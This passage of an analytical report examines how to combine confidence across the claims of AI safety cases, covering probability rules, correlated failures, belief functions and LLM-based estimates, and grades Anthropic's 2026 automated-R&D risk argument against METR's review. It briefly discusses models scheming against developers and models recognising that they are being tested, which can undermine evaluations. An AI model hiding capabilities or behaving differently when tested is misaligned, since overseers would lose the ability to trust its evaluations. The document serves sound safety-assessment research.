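| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and each is more likely if the earlier ones hold | Product, using 89% and 95% for the second and third claims | 76.1% |
| Each covers a different situation, and the situations matter equally | Average | 85% |
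| Each supports the same conclusion, but they overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

A reader who sees only the three grades therefore can't tell whether the whole deserves 55% or 99.7%.

The seven-day shutdown belongs in the third row. Nobody can revise a safety case in response to an undetected attack, and Barrett and colleagues had already defined the later steps as following the earlier ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product was exact here, so the low result came from the low inputs, not the rule.

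Averaging needs more caution. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%. Assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the developer has dealt with them, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. That figure is reasonable if only one of these situations will arise. But a public AI model will face many hazards at once, because some users will ask for help with hacking while others ask about pathogens. If the top claim is that the model is safe in all three respects, and the three parts are independent, the right figure is the product, 68%.

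### The conjunction problem in court

Suppose a woman sues a driver over a back injury. She has to prove that the driver was careless and that the crash, rather than an earlier fall, caused the injury. The evidence makes each of these elements 70% likely, and they are independent. Each meets the civil standard of being more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. If the jury checks the elements one at a time, she wins even though at least one of them is probably false. Cohen used this *conjunction problem* in *The Probable and the Provable* to argue that legal proof is not a matter of ordinary probability.

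The simplest reply is that the jury should apply the standard to the whole claim, and then she loses. Critics object that the proof required for each element would then depend on how many elements the law happens to list. With four independent elements, each would need a probability of about 84%.

Another reply is that elements are seldom independent. If careless drivers tend to cause worse crashes, proof of carelessness makes it more likely that the crash caused the injury. If carelessness were 70% likely, and proof of it raised the chance of causation from 70% to 85%, the probability of both would be just under 60%, and the plaintiff would deserve to win. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since some elements are unrelated.

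Pardo and Allen avoid the multiplication by comparing whole explanations. The plaintiff's account, that the driver was careless and the crash caused her injury, has a probability of 49%. The rival accounts are that the driver was careless but the fall caused the injury (21%), that the crash caused it but the driver was careful (21%), and that she is wrong on both points (9%), so hers is the best single explanation. Cohen's own solution was a different kind of probability, in which a combination of claims is as well supported as its least supported part.

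Only the first two replies are much use to a board deciding whether to release a model. A court has to choose between two parties, and it may be fair to choose the one with the better account, but a board needs to know the total chance that something is wrong. Here that chance is 51%, no matter how many different accounts it is split among. The standard of proof should therefore apply to the top claim. If a reviewer requires only that each claim be 95% likely, a case with ten independent claims that just meet that standard will pass with only a 60% chance that all ten are true.

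### Separate lines of argument and shared failures

Doubt shrinks when a developer has several arguments for the same claim and any one of them would be enough. If two independent arguments each fail 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time. A third such argument would reduce the doubt to 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each line's risk of failure comes from a shared cause. There is a 5% chance that this cause defeats both lines, plus a chance of about 0.3% that they fail for separate reasons. The total chance of both failing is therefore about 5%, and a third line with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. A less reliable second line could help more if it shared no weakness with the first. If it failed 20% of the time, the chance of both failing would be 2%.

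Several tests in a safety case can easily share a source of error without the developer noticing. For example, a developer might test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, a search for flaws in real code and a simulated attack on a network. If the model does poorly on all three, but the same staff used the same prompts and tools each time, the results are not independent evidence that it is weak at hacking, because one better method of elicitation could overturn them all. Tests can also share a source of error if they use the same automated grader or if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

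Safeguards can fail together too. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven general conditions in which such techniques might fail, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable differences between them. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't give developers a measured correlation to use in a safety case.

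When every part is necessary, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget might support detecting attacks, revising the safety case and carrying out the shutdown. A well-funded team would probably do all three well, so the chance that all three succeed could be higher than the product of their separate chances. An author who ignores shared causes can therefore be too pessimistic in one part of a safety case and too optimistic in another.

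Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly make independence a side-claim that needs its own support, but their calculation can lower confidence when evidence is added. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in a claim because of testing and 90% confident because of a separate analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the assessors' confidence in independence, here 90%, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone provided. But even if the two lines of evidence overlapped completely, the assessors would still have the 95% from testing. Including that 10% possibility in the calculation gives about 99%.

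### Keeping "unknown" apart from "false"

A single probability of 50% could describe either an unstudied claim or a fair coin. *Dempster–Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by letting a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose a reviewer commits 60% to "the model is safe" and 10% to "the model is not safe", and leaves 30% open. The *belief* in safety is 60%, and its *plausibility* is 90%, because only 10% is committed against it.

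| State of the evidence | Belief in safety | Plausibility of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | 0% | 100% |
| Partial evidence, mostly favourable | 60% | 90% |
| Known to be unsafe | 0% | 0% |

The first and last rows have the same belief in safety, but their plausibility differs because one claim is unknown and the other is false.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related method called subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, a common version is:

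belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give 80% belief and 20% uncertainty. If a second, independent source supplies another eight favourable results, belief rises to 89% and uncertainty falls to 11%. If the second source depends on the first, Herd and colleagues would use a different formula that averages the two opinions, and the figures stay at 80% and 20%. An assessor still has to judge whether the sources are independent and choose the formula accordingly, because the method can't determine this.

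Dempster's rule for combining sources can also give strange answers when the sources disagree. Suppose two reviewers both think a safety case has exactly one serious flaw. The first is 99% sure the flaw is in the monitoring and gives 1% to the training records. The second is 99% sure it is in the tests and gives 1% to the training records. The rule discards every combination in which the reviewers contradict each other, then rescales what is left to total 100%. Only the training records remain, so the rule is 100% certain the flaw is there, although both reviewers thought that very unlikely.

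*Bayesian networks* deal better with dependence. An assessor draws an arrow from each factor to the factors it affects, then estimates how likely each factor is under every combination of those that affect it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that might pass its tests because it is correct or because whatever judges the results is faulty. With their invented figures, incorrect software passes 33% of the time, but only 13% if the developer first checks that the specification is suitable for testing. An AI developer could model a faulty automated grader in the same way.

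In such a network, a yes-or-no claim that depends on ten others requires 1,024 estimates, one for each combination of answers, unless the assessor assumes a simpler pattern. Software can't derive the network from the safety case, because the diagram of an argument doesn't show which claims share a cause. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the figures in their example were "plucked from the air". They value the exercise mainly because it makes assessors think about dependence, and would reserve it for the parts of an argument where dependence is complicated.

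### The evidence against calculating confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then varied it to see whether the results stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. The other three had no worked example that they could fairly vary, so those methods did not pass the test either.

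One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. When the evidence that the developer had dealt with one of them turned strongly negative, a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory lowered support for the top claim only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, and support fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same. In another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

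Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods worked. The developers of one had tested it on 31 master's students, apparently using the same data to set the method's parameters and to check its accuracy. The developers of another had surveyed 21 safety experts who had only seen a presentation about it, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to show that different assessors get similar results, that harmless differences in how someone writes an argument don't change the result much, and that systems with low scores have more accidents.

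Practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Of the 19 whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed them unfavourably, one viewed them favourably, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce complicated evidence to a single number. The one who approved had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could provide useful estimates for them. These are opinions from a small group, so they are better evidence about whether engineers would use such methods than about whether the methods are accurate.

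Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Graydon and Holloway's examples don't affect their approach, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Reviewers would reject the case with strong evidence against one hazard before anyone calculated an average. Developers can then use the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work would help, and the absolute values matter much less. In the shutdown example, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would nearly double the result, while raising confidence in the revision of the safety case to 100% would increase it by less than a quarter. A developer could use this comparison even if all the inputs were somewhat wrong.

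The reply defends the method against the worst examples, but nobody has shown that the comparisons lead to safer systems. It is also less helpful for frontier AI, because doubts about whether tests predict behaviour outside the tests would usually leave the case unsupported, so developers would rarely reach the calculation. A developer might calculate a percentage anyway, and a board would then see it without being told that it is meaningful only if the case is already supported.

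### Language models as a source of estimates

These calculations all need probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose getting them from language models through the *Delphi method*, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They used this method to get estimates for the eight defeaters in the cyber template. They gave the 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini roles such as economist or policy analyst and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates became similar enough. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed stable.

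Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Disagreement within the panel also seemed to be a sign of error, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

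Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question. The panel did give less extreme answers than the human forecasters. A safety case needs estimates that separate strong claims from weaker ones, including at probabilities close to 100%, where the difference between 99% and 99.9% determines whether a case with fifty components is strong enough.

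Metaculus questions also differ from those in a safety case because anyone can check their answers later, while a claim such as "the developer would shut the model down under commercial pressure" may never be tested in practice. Barrett and colleagues stress that their method is reproducible, and ten repeated runs gave similar estimates. But copies of the model may all share a mistake, and a newer model might forecast better without removing that problem. The method seems most useful for finding claims on which estimates vary, so that people can examine them.

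### Combining grades that are not numbers

Many assessors prefer words to numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers graded evidence that Google DeepMind's models could not secretly work against their developers. They used five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The tests of stealth and of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) each gave moderate confirmation of a narrow claim about what the tests measured, but only weak confirmation of the broader claim about what the models could do in real use.

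These grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so nobody can add or average them without inventing numbers. One method that Graydon and Holloway reviewed averages scores on a scale from −2 for "strongly unsatisfied" to 2 for "strongly satisfied", with 0 for "unknown". If one claim scores 2 and another scores −2, the average is 0, so a case with a known failure gets the same grade as a case that nobody has examined.

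An assessor can still find the lowest or highest grade, because this only requires that the grades can be ranked. If every part of a case is necessary, the chance that all of them hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely part. Grading a case by its weakest part is therefore a safe way to reject a case, but not to accept one. Fifty independent parts that each have a 99.3% chance of holding would get a grade of 99.3% by this rule, although the chance that they all hold is about 70%. Cohen's solution to the conjunction problem has the same drawback if a board reads the result as a probability.

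When a claim is supported by alternative lines of argument, the overall case is at least as strong as the best line, because a poor second argument doesn't weaken a good first one. It may be stronger, but verbal grades alone can't show by how much. For example, if a model needed both stealth and situational awareness to work against its developer, showing that it lacked either one would be enough to rule this out. Weak evidence that it lacked each might then combine into a stronger case, unless the model had recognised both sets of tests.

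For a more exact check, Kaur suggests calculating the most confidence that each kind of evidence could justify and rejecting any safety case that claims more than those limits together allow. Kaur has worked out such a limit only for benchmarks that find no harm, not for human trials, expert judgments or studies of a model's internal workings. There is no formula yet for combining the limits, and Kaur doubts that the idea would work in real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.

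Until someone solves that problem, an author who grades in words should not calculate an overall grade. The author can instead put the lowest grade among the necessary claims next to the top claim as a ceiling, and state how many necessary claims there are and which of them depend on the same assumption. A board that reads "no better than moderate, with 14 necessary claims, 9 of which depend on one elicitation method" knows which assumption to test first, but it still has to judge how far below moderate the whole case falls.

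## One AI safety claim graded under each scheme

In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which covers all its models, the most capable of which was Claude Opus 4.6. One of the four risks in the report is that AI might automate research and development (R&D) in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. A country could then gain an overwhelming technological lead, AI systems with dangerous goals could turn new technology against people, or AI could improve faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was "very low". Its argument is only five pages long and METR reviewed it in detail, so it is a convenient example for comparing grading schemes.

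### From a staff survey to "very low"

The argument has four parts, each resting on the one before:

1. None of 16 staff in a survey thought that Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.
2. Opus 4.6 therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an "early proxy" for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D in any field is therefore very low.

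Anthropic relied on a survey because its tests had become too easy. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of AI research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out entry-level ability only if it scored below 0.6. A score above 0.6 doesn't show that the model matches an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic can't use the test to rule that out. The system card for Opus 4.6 therefore left automated tests out of the decision, and Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this ability now took judgments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), was alarmed that the company had gone ahead based on a staff survey.

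The wording also becomes stronger in places without new evidence. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is "not at (or very close to)" full automation, but in the summary it describes the model as "far from" it. It also first calls its evidence sufficient to consider the risk "low for the time being", then two pages later calls the risk "very low".

### The missing answer and the lowest box

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey could not support much of a conclusion. The lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

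The difference between those two people could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that can replace an entry-level researcher has a 10% chance of being able to automate whole fields, and that a model that can automate whole fields has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, if the chance that the model can replace the researcher is 1%, and about one in 200 if that chance is 49%.

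In Anthropic's favour, replacing one junior employee is much easier than automating all of AI research. A model that probably can't replace the employee is even less likely to automate the research, so the survey is stronger evidence against full automation than the 50% figure suggests. But Anthropic didn't estimate how much less likely, and a reader can't work it out from the survey.

Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold only after following up with the five who had first chosen a higher answer. It did not follow up with those who had given the more reassuring answer. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, contrary to the earlier account that all five had changed their answers. The company had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer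 as a no. After the follow-up, 15 participants had put the chance below 50% and one had given no direct answer.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards that the company might have had to adopt, and staff read at the start that their answers would help decide the matter. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

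Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. It doesn't say in which direction it expects Anthropic's staff to be wrong. A "no" from them is more reassuring than it looks if they tend to overrate AI, and less reassuring than it looks if they underrate what better tools could add. METR is especially sceptical when people who have spent little time with a model guess at the most it could do.

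METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model.

### Other fields and partial automation

Even a perfect survey would have covered only AI research. METR thought that AI would probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this, ideally by comparing models with human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate this because it lacked the expertise.

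In the version of its safety policy that took effect that month, Anthropic justified testing AI research first on the grounds that it probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. The first reason gives some basis for expecting AI research to come early, though Anthropic offered no data for it. The second only explains why the company would prefer to test there.

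Some results in the model's system card make the order less certain. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was its first model to cross the lower thresholds on all six short computational biology tasks in one set, and that it beat human experts on another biology test. The model was therefore passing biology tests at the same time as AI research tests. These results don't refute the proxy, because much of biology depends on slow laboratory work that the tests don't include, but they show that Anthropic had material for the comparison METR wanted.

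METR's other main objection was that AI could be dangerous without automating research completely. If AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously. Anthropic's policy covered this case, since its threshold for automated R&D included models that could "dramatically accelerate" research. At the time, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. But the risk report's argument was about full automation.

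The report did contain some evidence about speed. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on things like computing power. Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but it had "low confidence in this".

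### Agreement without adequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that the report's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

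The record of public use is valuable because it covers other fields directly, without relying on the proxy. It would miss a government or company that had automated some of its research and not disclosed it.

METR scored five claims and marked its agreement as "Uncertain" for only one, the claim that the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. It therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted the step that led to it. METR also rated no issues "critical", although it probably would have rated some that way without the outside evidence. A reader who looked only at the severity grades could easily overestimate the February argument.

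### The grades side by side

The grades in the table are this report's own, not METR's or Anthropic's. They cover what Anthropic published in February, corrected for the missing answer, and leave out the evidence that persuaded METR. The source codes follow the Admiralty system, and the likelihoods follow the UK yardstick.

| Claim | Evidence label | Source code | Likelihood and confidence | Burden and standard of proof | Main defeaters |
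|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 16 thought the model met the threshold | Directly evidenced for 15, unknown for one | B3 | Likely. Low confidence, because one answer is missing. | Not met for "none"; met for "15 of 16" | The missing answer; selective follow-up |
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research | Inferred | F2 | Almost certain. Moderate confidence. | Met | Staff may forecast badly; a test no longer rules out entry-level ability |
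| AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Unknown | F6 | No basis for a range. | Not met; no evidence produced | No comparison with other fields |
| The risk in any field is very low | Unknown | F3 | Remote chance of catastrophe, up to about 5%. Low confidence. | Not met | Partial automation could also be dangerous; the proxy lacks support |

Anthropic gets a B for reporting its own survey. It volunteered the five awkward answers in the system card, and METR found its summaries generally consistent with the private material, but Anthropic miscounted. The staff get an F in the second row because their ability to forecast what models can do is untested. Anthropic gets an F in the last two rows because it has no useful record of judging other sciences or the risk of catastrophe.

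The burden of proof is on Anthropic because it made the claim and holds most of the evidence. The standard is clear and convincing evidence, which judges put at about 75% probability. This is lenient when the possible loss is a catastrophe, but the final claim still doesn't meet it.

The last row is "unknown" because it depends on the proxy, which no evidence supports. With METR's outside evidence, it would become "inferred", since months of public use are another reason to think the model hasn't automated other fields.

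### What each scheme catches

The source-grading code doesn't account for the survey's lowest option being "<50% chance". Even if the staff were honest, the count were correct, and a second team confirmed every answer, the survey wouldn't show that the chance was very low. Anyone who has to write down a likelihood finds this problem quickly, because the answers don't support a range narrower than 0% to 50%. A reviewer looking for defeaters would record it as an undercutting defeater, since the answers may be genuine and still not justify the conclusion.

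The source-grading code is better at showing how much depends on one company. The survey appears in the system card, the risk report and METR's review, but all three accounts come from Anthropic. GovAI, an AI governance research group, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's risk reports in general "still largely rely on self-reporting". Someone who listed only defeaters might never notice this dependence, because each document looks sound.

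Any scheme that grades the links one at a time can easily miss partial automation. All the links about full automation could be true and the risk could still be high, because the argument leaves out this route to catastrophe. METR found the gap by asking what else could lead to the same harm, which is how a search for defeaters should work. Comparing the argument with Anthropic's threshold would also have revealed the gap.

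Only the burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is balanced. Under its policy, Anthropic treats a model as over the threshold for automated R&D when the company *determines* that it is. If nobody can tell, the model counts as below the threshold, and the policy's recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety doesn't yet apply. The 0.6 mark instead put the burden on the developer, because a model had to score below it before Anthropic would rule the ability out. Discussing Anthropic's next major model in *Claude Mythos: The System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz argued for asking whether the results were inconsistent with the model being a replacement for an entry-level researcher (the original sentence had a stray "not", which a reader pointed out). That question also leaves the burden with the developer.

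Only the likelihood column addresses what "very low" means, but the yardstick's lowest band is too broad to be useful. Anthropic gave no figure, so nobody can tell whether the claim METR agreed with was the one Anthropic had made.

None of the schemes would have revealed the missing answer. METR learned of it from correspondence with Anthropic, and an outsider who had only the published report would have graded the count as directly evidenced.

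### Where two careful graders would disagree

Graders are most likely to disagree about the proxy. Another grader could call it "inferred", because Anthropic's policy gives a reason for it and METR thought it probably correct. The table labels it "unknown" because the policy gives no data to support that reason and the reviewers who found it plausible hadn't checked it. The choice also changes the label on the final claim, so the graders should record which facts they agree on and what evidence would settle the disagreement. They might agree, for example, that comparing models with experts in AI research, biology and cybersecurity would settle it.

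Graders could also disagree about the 0.613 score. Whoever designed the test chose the 0.6 threshold by judgment, and the model passed it by only 0.013. One grader might ignore so small a difference, while another might think that a company shouldn't discount a threshold just after a model has crossed it. The second grader seems right about the procedure, even if the score hardly changes the probability that the model can automate AI research.

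A third disagreement would be about the source grade. Anthropic published the five original answers, which a less open company could have left out, but it also reported a missing answer as favourable. Some graders would give it a C for that. Grading the company separately for disclosing results and for summarising them would help.

Finally, two careful graders could disagree if one assessed the February document and wrote "not established" while the other assessed the claim and wrote "probably true". METR avoided this confusion by giving both answers and explaining that they relied on different evidence.

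### The paragraph with its claims marked

Anthropic could have written the following in February, using only facts it already had:

> We asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven put the chance below 50%. When we questioned the other five again, four agreed with the eleven and one did not answer directly (*directly evidenced*). The model scored 0.613 on our research tasks, so this test no longer rules out entry-level ability (*directly evidenced*). We think Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research, because staff report that it cannot manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week (*inferred; assumes that better tools would not change this*). We have not tested whether AI will automate AI research before other dangerous fields (*unknown*). Progress in AI seems to have been steady, which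 suggests that partial automation has not yet sped it up dangerously (*inferred; low confidence*). We believe the overall risk is low, but we have not established this for fields other than AI research (*unknown*). We will compare the model with experts in biology and cybersecurity, and will revise this assessment if the model is closer to replacing them than to replacing our own researchers.

This version is longer and less reassuring than the original claim, and a company's lawyers might dislike the word "unknown" next to a risk of catastrophe. But METR reached much the same view of the evidence, and a reader of this version could have reached it without private correspondence. By May, Anthropic could have cited the months of public use and changed the last label to "inferred".

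### What Anthropic did next

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to make clear that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR wrote its updated review on that assumption, but it is unclear whether Anthropic made the changes. A copy of the February report on Anthropic's website still has the original sentence about "none of the participants". The company's log of policy changes lists no corrections to the report up to 26 May, though the log isn't meant for corrections to reports.

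Anthropic had repeated the survey in April, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, one of 18 people thought this model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. *Section 2*, another set of notes on the system card, adds that four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

This looks like a sharp rise from the published count of zero for Opus 4.6, but like no rise from the five of 16 who initially gave a higher answer in February, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. To make such surveys comparable, Anthropic would need to publish both the first and final answers each time.

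In July, Anthropic adopted a threshold that a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. The second condition covers the partial automation that METR had found missing from the February argument. A survey about one entry-level job provides little evidence about whether either condition is met.

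The August risk report used a wider range of evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic interviewed people about robotics and biotechnology and also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons and other fields. This began to supply the missing argument about other fields, but the support was thin because the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged that AI progress had not yet doubled in speed. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", in a passage quoted by Axios. The later system card for Mythos 5.1 still rates the risk from automated AI research as "low" and the model as "well below" human researchers.

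The August report also introduced CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company's strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is more informative than a box marked "<50% chance", because readers can see how far the model is from 85% and how quickly later models approach it. But Opus 4.6 also had a threshold to stay below, and when it scored 0.613, Anthropic relied on a survey instead. The company should therefore state now what it will do when a model reaches 85%.
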